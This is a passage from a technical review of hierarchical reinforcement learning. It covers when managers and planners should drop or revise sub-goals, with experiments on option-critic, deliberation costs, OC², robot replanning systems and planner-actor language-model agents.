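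Gürtler and colleagues also tried adding a clock time to HAC's sub-goals, which lowered its success on Platforms. If the worker missed the deadline, HAC kept the now unreachable sub-goal, and the manager had to wait until the worker had used up its attempts. HiTS avoids this because it also returns control to the manager when the worker misses a deadline.

HiTS used more sub-goals around the time the racket met the ball, and the manager could set longer ones while the ball was far away. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that commits to up to ten actions at a time in a large ant maze. The agent's estimated value was highest for a single action in states that were changing fast, for all ten actions where successive states were strongly correlated, and for an intermediate number where both factors mattered, although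 the differences were small. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) likewise concludes that no single length of commitment is best for robots that learn by imitation, because longer commitments make it harder to react to unexpected changes.

Letting the HiTS manager choose sub-goals more often also helped only up to a point. On Platforms, Gürtler and colleagues increased the number of sub-goals allowed per episode and shortened each one's maximum duration in proportion. A small increase improved success, but a larger one reduced it.

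### Dropping a timed sub-goal early

The HiTS manager sets the time of its next choice in advance, so it can prepare for a ball it has seen but cannot respond to a bridge that opens early. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) adds a way to drop the sub-goal before its time is up. The manager's network proposes a sub-goal at every step, and the system, called EAT, compares it with the current one.

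They tested two rules for switching. One replaces the current sub-goal if the estimated value of the proposed one is higher by at least half the usual variation in such estimates. The other compares the speed and direction that each sub-goal requires. With the setting they used, EAT switches between sub-goals that require the same speed if their directions differ by more than 60°.

A manager that explores by choosing partly at random could propose a different sub-goal at every step even if nothing had changed. EAT therefore reuses the random numbers that produced the current sub-goal, so a new proposal mainly reflects a change in the situation.

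EAT also discounts rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. Otherwise, the manager could make a future disaster seem less important by choosing more often. Changing the discount without allowing early switches sped up learning on Drawbridge but made little difference elsewhere.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared EAT with HiTS on five predictable tasks and on random versions of two of them. In the random Drawbridge, the bridge opens at step 400, 500 or 600. In the random Platforms, a moving platform has a 0.5% chance of freezing at each step, up to twice per episode.

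Both versions of EAT did considerably better than HiTS on the two random tasks. EAT had no advantage on the original Platforms, which is the same task without the freezing, and this is good evidence that the random events created the need for revision. But EAT did improve on HiTS in the predictable Drawbridge, where it succeeded almost every time. Nothing unexpected happens there, so the benefit must have come from correcting the manager's own poor choices.

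Bortkiewicz and colleagues also measured how long after a random event EAT dropped a sub-goal. In Drawbridge, many of the sub-goal changes came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to open, but not immediately. The bridge takes 63 steps to open far enough for the ship to pass, so a ship waiting just in front of it would crash if it set off as soon as the bridge moved. In Platforms, the changes were spread more evenly over time, probably because a frozen platform does not always require a new sub-goal straight away.

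### Effects that take time to appear

A manager that chooses often can give up before an action has had time to work. Suppose the delivery robot presses a button that opens a door 90% of the time, after a delay that is equally likely to be any number of steps from 1 to 8. If the manager has learned to expect a response after one step, it will treat the door as broken at step 2 and send the robot through the courtyard.

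With the correct delays, the manager would wait. After four steps without a response, the chance that the door works is still

0.9 × ½ / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1) = 82%

Suppose the rest of the journey takes 20 steps through the door and 45 through the courtyard. If the robot waits until step 8 at the latest, it can expect to need another 27 steps in total, so it should keep waiting until then. At step 8, the manager can be sure that the door is broken and should immediately switch to the courtyard.

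The manager could reconsider at every step here without harm if its value estimates depended on how long ago the robot pressed the button. A minimum holding period of eight steps would also prevent the mistake, but it would slow the manager's response to everything else.

In *DECHRL*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied delayed effects in simplified versions of Minecraft and in another grid world. In one task, the agent has to collect wood and stone, make a stick and a stone axe, and then mine silver ore. Each result appears after a random delay of up to 4 or 8 steps. Their system learns which actions and objects cause which changes, and how long each change usually takes. It builds sub-goals from these causes and uses the learned delays to train the policies for reaching those sub-goals.

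Zhao and colleagues tested how much the delays mattered by giving the same hierarchy different information about them. Learning the full range of delays worked best. Using only the average delay for each effect worked worse when delays varied a lot, and assuming the maximum delay for every effect worked much worse when that maximum was longer. Adding recent history to the agent's state was fairly reliable, but never as good as learning the delays.

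CDHRL, an earlier system, checked for every effect after a single step and performed poorly on the silver task. It improved greatly when Zhao and colleagues changed it to check after the maximum delay. On the iron-making task, this modified version did slightly better than their own system when delays were short and fairly regular, but worse when delays were longer or more variable.

They modified HAC in the same way and also taught it the sub-goals in the right order. It then did reasonably well on the two simpler tasks but struggled with silver and iron. One policy at each level had to handle sub-goals with very different delays.

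These results show that an agent learns badly if it looks for an effect at the wrong time. They do not test whether a trained manager gives up on good sub-goals too early, because Zhao and colleagues never varied how soon the manager could revise them. Bortkiewicz and colleagues recorded when their managers switched sub-goals, but did not force them to switch earlier or later. A direct test could use a door button that is sometimes slow and sometimes broken, and make the same trained manager wait at least one, four or eight steps before revising a sub-goal. It would measure how often the robot leaves a working button and how long it stays at a broken one.

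## Learning when to switch sub-goals

EAT replaces the current sub-goal only when a new one looks better by a margin set in advance. An agent can also learn when to switch. Most research on this deals with options, where the agent learns the termination condition β(s), the probability that an option ends on arrival in state s.

### Option-critic

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained every part of a hierarchy on the task's reward, without sub-goals or intrinsic reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns a policy and a termination condition for each option, and a manager learns which option to choose.

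On arrival in each new state, the agent estimates the advantage of continuing the current option o:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q is the value of continuing, and V is the value of letting the manager choose again. Training then changes the termination condition in the direction

−A(s, o) × ∇β(s, o)

When the delivery robot finds the east door locked, continuing is worth −60 and choosing again is worth −45. The advantage of continuing is −15, so the update makes the option more likely to end there. A positive advantage would make it less likely to end. This is a gradual version of the interruption theorem's rule. Once the agent has learned the termination probabilities β, it can decide whether to stop without comparing values at every step.

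Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid by moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, it recovered faster than two flat agents. When it had four or eight options, they tended to end near doorways, which were the hand-chosen sub-goals in the 1999 experiment.

### Why options shrink to a single step

If the manager always chooses the best option, V equals the highest Q. The advantage is then zero for the best option and negative for all the others, so training can raise β but never lower it.

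When a manager sometimes explores, its best option has a small positive advantage. Suppose two options are worth −20 and −21, and the manager picks the better one 95% of the time. The average value V is then −20.05, so the advantages are +0.05 and −0.95. The push to end the worse option is therefore 19 times as strong as the push to continue the better one.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. If two options are equally good but their estimates fluctuate, each looks like the worse one about half the time. An option's β rises when it looks worse and hardly falls when it looks better. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) attributes the collapse partly to this kind of noise.

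The task's reward does not penalize the collapse, because an agent can solve any MDP optimally with single actions. Bacon and colleagues noticed the problem in their Atari experiments and added 0.01 to the advantage to make options last longer.

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analyses the rule that this training approaches, which continues an option only if Q is strictly higher than V. If the manager picks the option with the highest estimate and the ending rule uses the same estimates, Q can never be higher than V. Every option then ends after one step, just as it would under a fixed rule that always ends the option.

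If the manager explores by favouring options it has rarely tried, but the ending rule ignores this preference, the rule can block exploration. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and another always gives 0.5. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the first two tries of the better option both give 0, which makes its estimated value 0. The manager's exploration preference may favour trying it again, but the ending rule compares 0 with 0.5 and continues the worse option, so the agent never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

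In this example, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, but only with the logarithm of that number for an agent that chooses at every step. The interruption theorem still holds because it assumes correct values. Here, the ending rule acts on a wrong estimate and prevents the agent from correcting it. Liu and Jing also give an example where blocking exploration helps because the agent has already found the best option.

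They then compared learned endings with a forced choice at every step in five versions of the four-room grid, with 350 runs per setting. The table shows the difference in steps to the goal over the last 100 training episodes.

| Number of options | Learned endings compared with choosing at every step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% to 24% fewer steps |
| 4 | Within about 5% either way |
| 8 | 11% to 37% more steps |

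In another set of runs, the agent lost a point per step, and Liu and Jing calculated the trained agents' performance exactly. Learned endings made no clear difference in these runs with any number of options. Increasing the number of options from one to eight reduced the average from about 960 steps to 117 with learned endings and to 122 with a choice at every step.

More options helped instead by making it more likely that the manager had a good one available in each cell. In one version of the grid, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 60% of cells, because its policy stopped exploring almost immediately. With eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4% of cells. Better exploration fixed the problem more directly, and when the rewards came only at the goal, it cut the average for an agent with a single option from 307 steps to 55. Option-critic's good results with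 many options are therefore weak evidence that it learns when to switch.

### The deliberation cost

*When Waiting is not an Option* subtracts a charge, η, from the agent's reward each time an option ends. The update to the termination condition becomes

−(A(s, o) + η) × ∇β(s, o)

so β rises only where the advantage is below −η. The table shows what the agent would learn to do in three situations if the robot loses 1 point per step.

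| Situation | Continue | Choose again | Advantage | η = 1 | η = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes look about equal | −40 | −39.7 | −0.3 | Continues | Continues |
| A trolley blocks part of the corridor | −43 | −40 | −3 | Ends | Continues |
| The door is locked | −60 | −45 | −15 | Ends | Continues |

With no penalty for switching, the option would end in all three cases. A penalty of 1 prevents a switch when the estimates differ by only 0.3, which may just be estimation error, but still lets the robot leave the locked door. With a penalty of 20, the robot stays at the door even though leaving would save 15 steps on average.

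The effect of η depends on the scale of the rewards. If the robot lost 10 points per step, all the advantages would be ten times as large. The robot would then leave the locked door even with η = 20.

A longer option spreads the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, the average is 0.02 for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues 90% of the time.

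*When Waiting is not an Option* tested this on four Atari games, with up to 80 million frames of training. Without a charge, the termination rate quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. With a charge, options lasted longer, and in Amidar, where the player moves around a grid of paths, they ended mainly at intersections. The final scores also improved, but only for some values of η:

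| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These scores are for a version that includes only the charge for ending the current option. A second version also includes future charges, and its scores were more erratic. On Asterix, it scored 700 with η = 0.01, 8,700 with η = 0.025 and 2,450 with η = 0.03. Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe the method as highly sensitive to η.

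### A price of thinking or a training aid

*When Waiting is not an Option* presents η as a penalty for the computation an agent uses to choose an option, and assumes that following the option then takes little computation. If so, η should reflect how much computation a choice requires, and a trained agent should still account for it.

Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, apply the idea to language models, where switching can take extra time. Many of these models contain groups of sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token (a word or part of a word). If the experts do not all fit in fast memory, the computer has to load some whenever the model needs a different set. They treat a set of available experts as an option and give each layer a controller that learns when to replace that set.

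In the model gpt-oss-20b, this reduced switching from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, while the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy on three benchmarks. Keeping only 16 of the 32 experts in each layer available would save about 37% of the memory. A higher η reduces switching further but can also reduce accuracy.

The charge can also help with training. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets η as how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one. This margin protects the agent from errors in its estimates, much as the margin of 2e does in the discussion of interruption. Under this reading, the best η should shrink as the estimates improve. A well-trained manager that can choose with little computation may not need a charge.

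*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* considers both the effort of choosing and errors in the agent's model of the world. It derives the best probability of ending an option for two kinds of error. One comes from learning the model from limited data. The other arises when something outside the agent's control changes during an option but the agent can observe the change only when the option ends. This gives η a clearer theoretical basis than it has in earlier algorithms, which treat it as a rule of thumb.

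### Predictable endings and long options during training

The termination critic avoids the collapse by learning where options should end without using the task's reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues train each option to end in predictable places by minimising the entropy of its final state. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally likely to end in any of four cells has an entropy of 2 bits. The option's policy still learns from the task's reward.

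They tested this in the four-room grid with a goal that moved every 20 episodes. The options ended in small areas, and the agent learned faster than option-critic with a deliberation cost, whose options tended to end either everywhere or nowhere. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) later changed the objective so that the agent no longer needs to model where each option ends, which makes the method practical in more environments.

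A manager can reliably combine options that end predictably, but predictable endings do not determine when it should revise a sub-goal. If an option normally ends beyond the east door and that door is locked, nothing makes the option end in front of it, so the agent would still need interruption or a time limit.

*Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) separates how long options last during training from how long the agent assumes they last when it learns their values. The agent can collect data with long options and learn from it the values of switching much sooner. Liu and Jing's work on choosing at every step recommends a similar combination. In this method, however, the designer sets both termination rates, so the agent learns which option to switch to but not how often to switch.

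In one test, the agent had to reach the corner of a grid using four options, each of which moved it in one direction until it reached the border. The border carried a small penalty, so the best route required the agent to leave each option early. Of the methods tested, only this one found a better route than following the options to the border. On Pinball, where the agent guides a ball through a maze, longer options during training also helped, but a simpler agent that cut its options short only after training did about as well.

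### Opportunity cost

A fixed penalty for switching is the same whether the current option is much better or much worse than the alternatives. *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture* (Leal, Melchiades and Ramos, 2025) uses a penalty that falls as an option lasts longer. But an option's age does not show whether it is still a good choice.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, base the charge on what the agent would lose by switching. Their system, OC², aims for a charge of

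C(s, o) = max(0, Q(s, o) − Q of the best other option)

If the current option is worth −20 and its best rival −30, the charge is 10. If the rival is worth −20 or more, there is no charge. The termination condition then changes in the direction

−(C(s, o) + γA(s, o)) × ∇β(s, o)

Suppose the manager always picks the best option and the charge equals its target. When the current option is the best, A is zero and C is the option's lead over its best rival, so the update makes the option less likely to end. When a rival is better, C is zero and A is negative, so the update makes the current option more likely to end. The robot at the locked door therefore learns to leave, since no fixed charge offsets the negative A.

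This addresses the main cause of collapse in option-critic, which is that almost nothing lowers the termination probability β for the best option. It protects less against errors than a fixed penalty does, because even a small error in favour of a rival option removes its penalty entirely.

An agent could not learn this charge by maximising its return. If its behaviour stays the same, a charge can only lower the return, so the best charge is always zero. For example, an agent that ends ten options in an episode at an average charge of 0.5 loses 5 points, ignoring discounting. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train a separate function to predict the gap in value by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the current gap.

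### OC² in Four Rooms and Pinball

Ammoura and colleagues first trained five versions of option-critic on Four Rooms for 5,000 episodes, with four options and ten random seeds. Every version reached the goal in all its test episodes. The table shows averages per episode and, for the number of steps, the standard deviation across seeds.

| System | Steps to the goal | Average option length | Changes of option |
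|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic without a charge | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed charge, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed charge, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Charge that falls with duration | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| OC² | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

OC² needed 28% fewer steps than option-critic without a charge, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. The system with by far the longest options also took the longest paths, so making options last longer is not enough to shorten paths.

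In Pinball, the agents trained for 250 episodes on one layout. Ammoura and colleagues then moved either the goal or the obstacles and continued training for another 250 episodes. The table shows the share of episodes in which the ball reached the goal. All three systems used the same discount factor, and the fixed charge was 0.02.

| Episodes | Fixed charge | Charge that falls with duration | OC² |
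|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, all 250 | 92.6% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Goal moved, first 10 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 52.0% |
| Goal moved, all 250 | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| Obstacles moved, first 10 | 87.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Obstacles moved, all 250 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

Success rates over the first ten episodes varied widely between runs. For the fixed charge after the goal moved, the standard deviation was 38.2 percentage points. Each run had a whole number of successes out of ten, so the average and standard deviation are possible only if eight runs had no successes, one had eight and one had ten. OC² also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, but its advantage did not come from a single lucky run.

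The result for moved obstacles is weaker. The same calculation shows that one run with the fixed charge failed in all ten episodes, while the other nine runs each succeeded in at least nine. Most of OC²'s lead over the fixed charge in those episodes therefore comes from that one run. OC² did reach the goal faster over the 250 episodes, averaging 198 steps compared with 374 for the fixed charge.

The fixed charge may also have been too small to matter. In Pinball, the agent gains 10,000 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 or 5 points per step, so a charge of 0.02 is tiny. Ammoura and colleagues chose the value that gave the best overall results for this baseline. However, they did not test option-critic without a charge in Pinball, so it is unclear whether the fixed charge had any effect there.

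They attribute the faster recovery to the old options losing value when the goal moves, which reduces the penalty for leaving them. This is plausible, but the Pinball results do not include the size of the penalty or the length of the options after the change. The goal and obstacles also moved between episodes, so the test, like Dayan and Hinton's maze, measured how fast the agent relearned the task and did not require it to respond to a change during an episode.

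Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that OC² depends on value estimates that rank the options correctly. After a change, the predicted charge may be out of date for a while and keep the agent on the wrong option. The charge also affects the values the agent uses to calculate its next target, and nobody has proved that this process converges. OC² also assumes that every option is available in every state.

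### From options to feudal sub-goals

A feudal manager could make the same comparison between the value of continuing with a sub-goal and the value of choosing again, and HTB already learns both values. EAT's margin for comparing values resembles a deliberation cost. The margin depends on how much the estimates usually vary, so unlike a fixed η, it adjusts to the scale of the rewards.

The opportunity cost is harder to transfer. These experiments used at most eight options, so an agent could easily find the best alternative. A manager that sets positions as sub-goals has infinitely many alternatives, including a point one centimetre from the current target. That point is worth almost the same as the target, so the opportunity cost would be close to zero everywhere. The manager would need a rule for which sub-goals count as different, such as EAT's 60° threshold for direction.

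The designer must also decide which reward determines when a sub-goal ends. Bacon and colleagues point out that option-critic can train both an option's policy and its ending on an extra reward. In a feudal system, the extra reward could be the worker's intrinsic reward, but the worker might then learn to drop sub-goals that are hard to reach, even if they are useful for the task. Training the ending on the manager's values would avoid this, while the worker still learned from its intrinsic reward.

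Ending a sub-goal at every step may also do less damage in a feudal system than in option-critic, where only the task's reward gives each option a purpose. A feudal worker's intrinsic reward gives every sub-goal a meaning even if the manager changes it often, and FeUdal Networks learned successfully with a new goal at every step. But a worker still needs enough time to practise reaching its sub-goals.

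None of the experiments with deliberation costs, the termination critic or OC² used a manager that sets sub-goals for a worker with an intrinsic reward. A useful test would add each method to a system such as HiTS, block routes at random during episodes, and compare the results with those of a manager that makes the same number of choices at fixed intervals.

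## Robots that replan during a task

A robot's motors need new commands many times a second, but a large model that plans a whole task may take seconds to answer. Many recent robots therefore have a slow planner that sets sub-goals and a fast controller that carries them out. The planner is often a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The controller is often a vision-language-action model, which produces movements instead. These planners act as managers, but most do not learn from the task's reward.

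### What the planner does after each sub-goal

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and the first sub-goal is to grasp the cup. After the attempt, the planner receives a new camera image and perhaps a reading from the gripper. If the robot is holding the cup, the planner moves on to the next sub-goal. If the gripper is empty, the planner can have the controller try again.

If a box is covering the cup, another attempt would probably fail too. The planner can then insert a recovery sub-goal, "move the box", and return to the cup afterwards. If the shelf is full, it needs a new plan. A retry keeps the same sub-goal, so only the recovery sub-goal and the new plan count as revision. (Agents that work in software and on the web use a similar loop.)

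### How the two levels learn

Few of these robots are strictly feudal, meaning that both levels learn from their own rewards. The legged robots in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), which have arms and carry boxes, come close. Both levels were trained by reinforcement learning. The high level was trained to fetch and deliver a box by commanding the speed of the body and the position of the gripper, and the lower level was trained to match those commands. *ALORE* (2026) uses a similar division for a legged robot that rearranges large objects.

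In *HierKick* (2026), a humanoid robot plays football. A "Coach Policy" learns from reward and acts five times a second, while the motion policy below it acts 50 times a second, so the holding period is ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. The lower levels of HierKick and the box-carrying robots finish training first, so the worker does not change while the manager learns.

Other robots learn from demonstrations. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) trained both levels on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. They cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. Another model then generated requests and interruptions that might have led to each skill, and the planner learned to choose the skill based on the request and the camera images.

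Hi Robot's planner chooses an instruction every second, or as soon as the user speaks. If the user says "that's not trash", the robot can put down a bowl it has picked up. Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The evaluator did not know which system was running. A flat version trained on the same data often failed to adapt to corrections.

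Hi Robot also compared its planner with GPT-4o, using the same controller for both. Hi Robot's instructions were over 40% more accurate on average than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o could change the instruction during a task, but it often lost track of the scene and produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". Being able to revise is therefore not enough if the planner misreads what has happened. The experiment did not include a planner that kept its first instruction, so it cannot show how much revision contributed.

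Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs an action model with a planner trained to reason about physical scenes. On eight long tasks, 22% of sub-tasks failed. When the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced that planner, 44.5% failed, mainly because planning errors rose from 9% to 25.5%. The experiment compared planners, but did not test different rules for when to replan.

The action model could sometimes revise its plan by itself. In one run, a bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left. The model then wrote a new step, which was to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

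### ORCHID with and without replanning

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replanning by turning it off in the same trained system. The simulated robot, ORCHID, has a planner that observes the scene and generates eight sub-goals, which are images of how the scene should look at later stages of the task.

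For each sub-goal, the controller compares the current scene with the target image and produces eight movements. The robot makes all eight without checking the camera, then starts on the next sub-goal whether or not it reached the previous one. If the task is still incomplete after all eight sub-goals, the planner generates a new set from the current scene. A robot that misses a block at the start may therefore make 64 movements before it gets a new plan.

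Training begins with 150 human demonstrations for each of 34 tasks in CALVIN, a simulated table with blocks, a drawer, a slider and lights. In each later round, the robot makes up to five attempts from each starting situation and keeps the first successful run. The images from that run become training examples for the planner, and its movements become examples for the controller.

Like HAC's hindsight actions, this trains the planner on places the controller has actually reached. However, ORCHID learns only from successful runs, and it uses the reward just to select them. Neither level learns to maximise a reward, so ORCHID is not strictly feudal.

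Grislain and colleagues tested each task from 30 starting situations. The table shows average success over three training runs, with standard errors.

| Policy | Without replanning | With replanning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations only | 83.3% ± 0.1 | 89.8% ± 0.5 | 6.5 points |
| After three rounds of self-training | 92.1% ± 0.3 | 95.2% ± 0.2 | 3.1 points |

Better first plans made failures rarer, but replanning remained just as effective when a first plan failed. Replanning initially cut the failure rate from 16.7% to 10.2%, and after three rounds it cut the rate from 7.9% to 4.8%, a reduction of 39% in both cases. The paper concludes that the robot relies less on replanning once its first plans are better, which is true in the sense that fewer runs need a second plan.

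Some of this benefit may come from extra time. In the published algorithm, a robot that cannot replan would stop after the eighth sub-goal, while one that can replan keeps going. Letting the robot repeat its original eight sub-goals would show how much the new plan adds.

In CALVIN, as in the simulated ant tasks, objects move only because of the robot's actions, so better training could remove most of the need for revision. That would not be true if a person might move a block after the planner had observed it.

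Grislain and colleagues attribute the better first plans partly to the two levels adapting to each other. To test this, they trained each level either on the human demonstrations or on an equal number of the robot's own successful runs. The table shows how many tasks in a row the robot completed, out of five.

| | Controller trained on demonstrations | Controller trained on the robot's runs |
|---|---|---|
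| Planner trained on demonstrations | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| Planner trained on the robot's runs | 2.45 | 2.89 |

Training only the planner on the robot's runs made its sub-goals easier to reach, but the robot completed fewer tasks. A sub-goal image leaves out details that matter, so the robot can match it and still have approached the block from the wrong angle. Most of the gain came from the controller. When Grislain and colleagues added the robot's runs to the demonstrations instead of replacing the demonstrations with them, the average rose to 3.64 after one round and 4.28 after three. The larger dataset and longer training therefore probably mattered more than the match between the planner and the controller.

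### When the first plan usually fails

Replanning made a much bigger difference in *VLCP* (2026), where a vision-language model writes a program that controls a simulated robot arm. The program reacts to the scene at every step, and the model can rewrite it every 50 steps. When the model could write only one program per episode, success fell to nearly zero in every type of scene, and the arm completed about a tenth as many tasks as it did with replanning.

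This is a good test of revision because the program could respond to the scene in both versions. The results probably differ from ORCHID's because the first plans differed in quality. VLCP's model had no training on these tasks, and its first program almost always failed, whereas ORCHID's first plan worked at least 83% of the time.

A second plan may still contain the same mistake. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) gave planners one chance to replan, and the robot reached its goal more often. But the final plan was logically correct more often in only one of 12 scenarios, and less often in three. Replanning mainly helped the robot correct misplaced objects.

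The planner's ability also matters in *VoLo* (2026), where a planner monitors the robot and helps it recover. The full system succeeded in 41.8% of trials, compared with 12.6% for the action model alone. The strongest planners raised the success rate by 19 to 29 percentage points, but a small open-weight one raised it by only 7. These figures include every benefit of having a planner, such as breaking the task into steps.

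### Recovery sub-goals in EMERGE-Policy

When a plan fails, ORCHID replaces all of it. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed EMERGE-Policy to try a smaller repair first. Its planner is a commercial AI agent that follows written instructions and directs existing controllers. Neither the planner nor the controllers need further training.

Each sub-goal specifies an object, the intended change and a criterion for completion. For example, when the robot is building a pyramid of paper cups, a sub-goal might be to move the fourth cup to the second layer, and it is complete when the cup rests upside down on two others.

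If the result does not meet the criterion, the planner writes a short diagnosis and places a recovery sub-goal on top of a stack. If the robot knocks over a cup in the bottom layer, for example, the recovery sub-goal is to put that cup back, and the robot works on it first. Once the cup is back, the planner removes the sub-goal and resumes the interrupted plan. If recovery keeps failing, for example twice in a row, the planner revises the whole plan.

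Fang and colleagues removed parts of the system on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with altered cameras, lighting, instructions and other conditions:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 93.9% |
| Without the agents that monitor execution and verify results | 91.2% |
| Without the model that predicts the outcomes of actions | 88.3% |
| Without the skill that evaluates outcomes | 85.6% |

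None of these versions isolates the effect of the recovery stack. The evaluation skill also helps choose between five possible movement sequences before the robot acts, so removing it causes worse choices as well as missed failures. The version without predictions has the same scores as one that uses a different controller, so the loss of 5.6 points may not come from prediction alone. A direct test would keep all the checks but have the robot respond to every failure with a completely new plan.

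They also tested the cup pyramid on a real robot, with 100 ordinary trials and 30 for each of four disturbances. When they interrupted the robot and took apart some of the pyramid, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 94% normally. A fixed list of placements would not replace the missing cups, so this result is good evidence that the system can recover. It does not show that a stack of recovery sub-goals works better than a new plan.

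The exact rates are uncertain. The reported success rates for two of the other disturbances are 85% and 92%, which are impossible with 30 trials that each either succeed or fail. Those figures may count partial successes or be based on a different number of trials.

### When people move the objects

In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) interfered with four tasks as a real robot arm performed them. They moved a roll of tape as the arm reached for it, removed a container as the gripper touched it, dropped an object onto an empty plate, and moved a bowl after the robot released a doll.

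The Pigey system uses a prompted vision-language model to direct two existing controllers. After each attempt to grasp an object, the system checks the width of the gripper and an image from the wrist camera. If the attempt failed, the robot looks for the object again and retries once. After a second failure, the planner gives the sub-goal to the other controller.

Pigey succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, with five trials per task. TiPToP, which plans a complete pick-and-place movement and carries it out without checking, succeeded in none. The action model π0.5, which reacts to camera images but received the instruction directly, succeeded in two. The gap is too large to be chance, but Pigey also has a reasoning model and a second controller, so replanning may not explain all of it.

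Four simpler tasks, such as putting an eggplant on a plate, needed little reasoning. Pigey succeeded in all 20 trials and TiPToP in 16. This suggests that checking the grasp helps even without interference, although two equally good systems would differ by this much about one time in ten.

A robot does not always need a new plan when an object moves. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), a language model plans the task and the robot repeatedly detects the objects as it works. The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 trials when the objects were moved during the task, compared with 77 of 80 when they were not. In two of the four tasks with moved objects, it succeeded in all 20 trials and never made a second plan. The sub-goal of putting one block on another is still correct after someone moves the blocks, so the controller needs only their new positions.

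### Slow answers and false successes

Planning more often can make a robot very slow. In *VRBench* (2026), vision-language models directing a simulated robot took an average total of 12.5 minutes per task to answer, compared with 1.15 minutes when they planned offline, without responding to the robot's progress. A real scene may change during that time, whereas a simulation can be paused.

The extra planning may also add little. Six models ranked in the same order on offline planning as on success when directing the robot. Models that plan well in advance therefore also tend to do well with feedback, though this does not show that feedback is unnecessary.

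Unnecessary checks take time as well. EMERGE-Policy's planner tended to insert extra movements to look at the cups again and check the gripper's position. When Fang and colleagues gave it advice about the task, it used 24.7% fewer planning steps per sub-goal and finished 16.3% sooner, with about the same success rate. Predicting and comparing possible movements adds 1.2 seconds each time the system chooses between them.

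A small model can detect problems while a large one isn't running. In *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026), a large action model plans a long sequence of movements, and a lightweight verifier triggers replanning if the robot drifts off course by more than a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces replanning but makes the robot less reliable. This is an event trigger for revising a sequence of movements rather than a sub-goal.

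Any such trigger depends on correctly judging whether something has gone wrong. When its developers tested Gemini Robotics 1.5 with the model's response time included, they found that judgements of success often went out of date while the robot was moving. In its eight long tasks, 4% of sub-tasks failed because the system ended them too early or too late. When the system ends a sub-task too early, it counts an unfinished sub-goal as complete and starts the next one from the wrong situation.

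Pigey reduces this risk by treating a grasp as a failure if the gripper sensor shows that the gripper is empty, even when the controller reports success. Even so, two of Pigey's four failures in 150 trials occurred because it mistakenly registered a success. Nothing then prompted the planner to revise, so being able to revise often did not help.

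## Language-model agents that revise their plans

Software agents often divide a task as these robots do. One language model breaks the task into steps, and another carries them out by clicking on web pages, running programs or playing a text-based game. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the feudal manager and worker as a model for this kind of delegation. Commands pass down in much the same way, but the learning is usually different. In many of these systems, the worker earns no reward for reaching a sub-goal, and some systems don't learn from reward at all.

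### Who learns, and from what

The simplest systems use two ready-made models, a planner and an actor, each with its own written instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. The planner sets a sub-goal, and the actor chooses actions until it reports that the sub-goal is complete or that it has run into difficulty. The planner then sets the next sub-goal or revises the current one.

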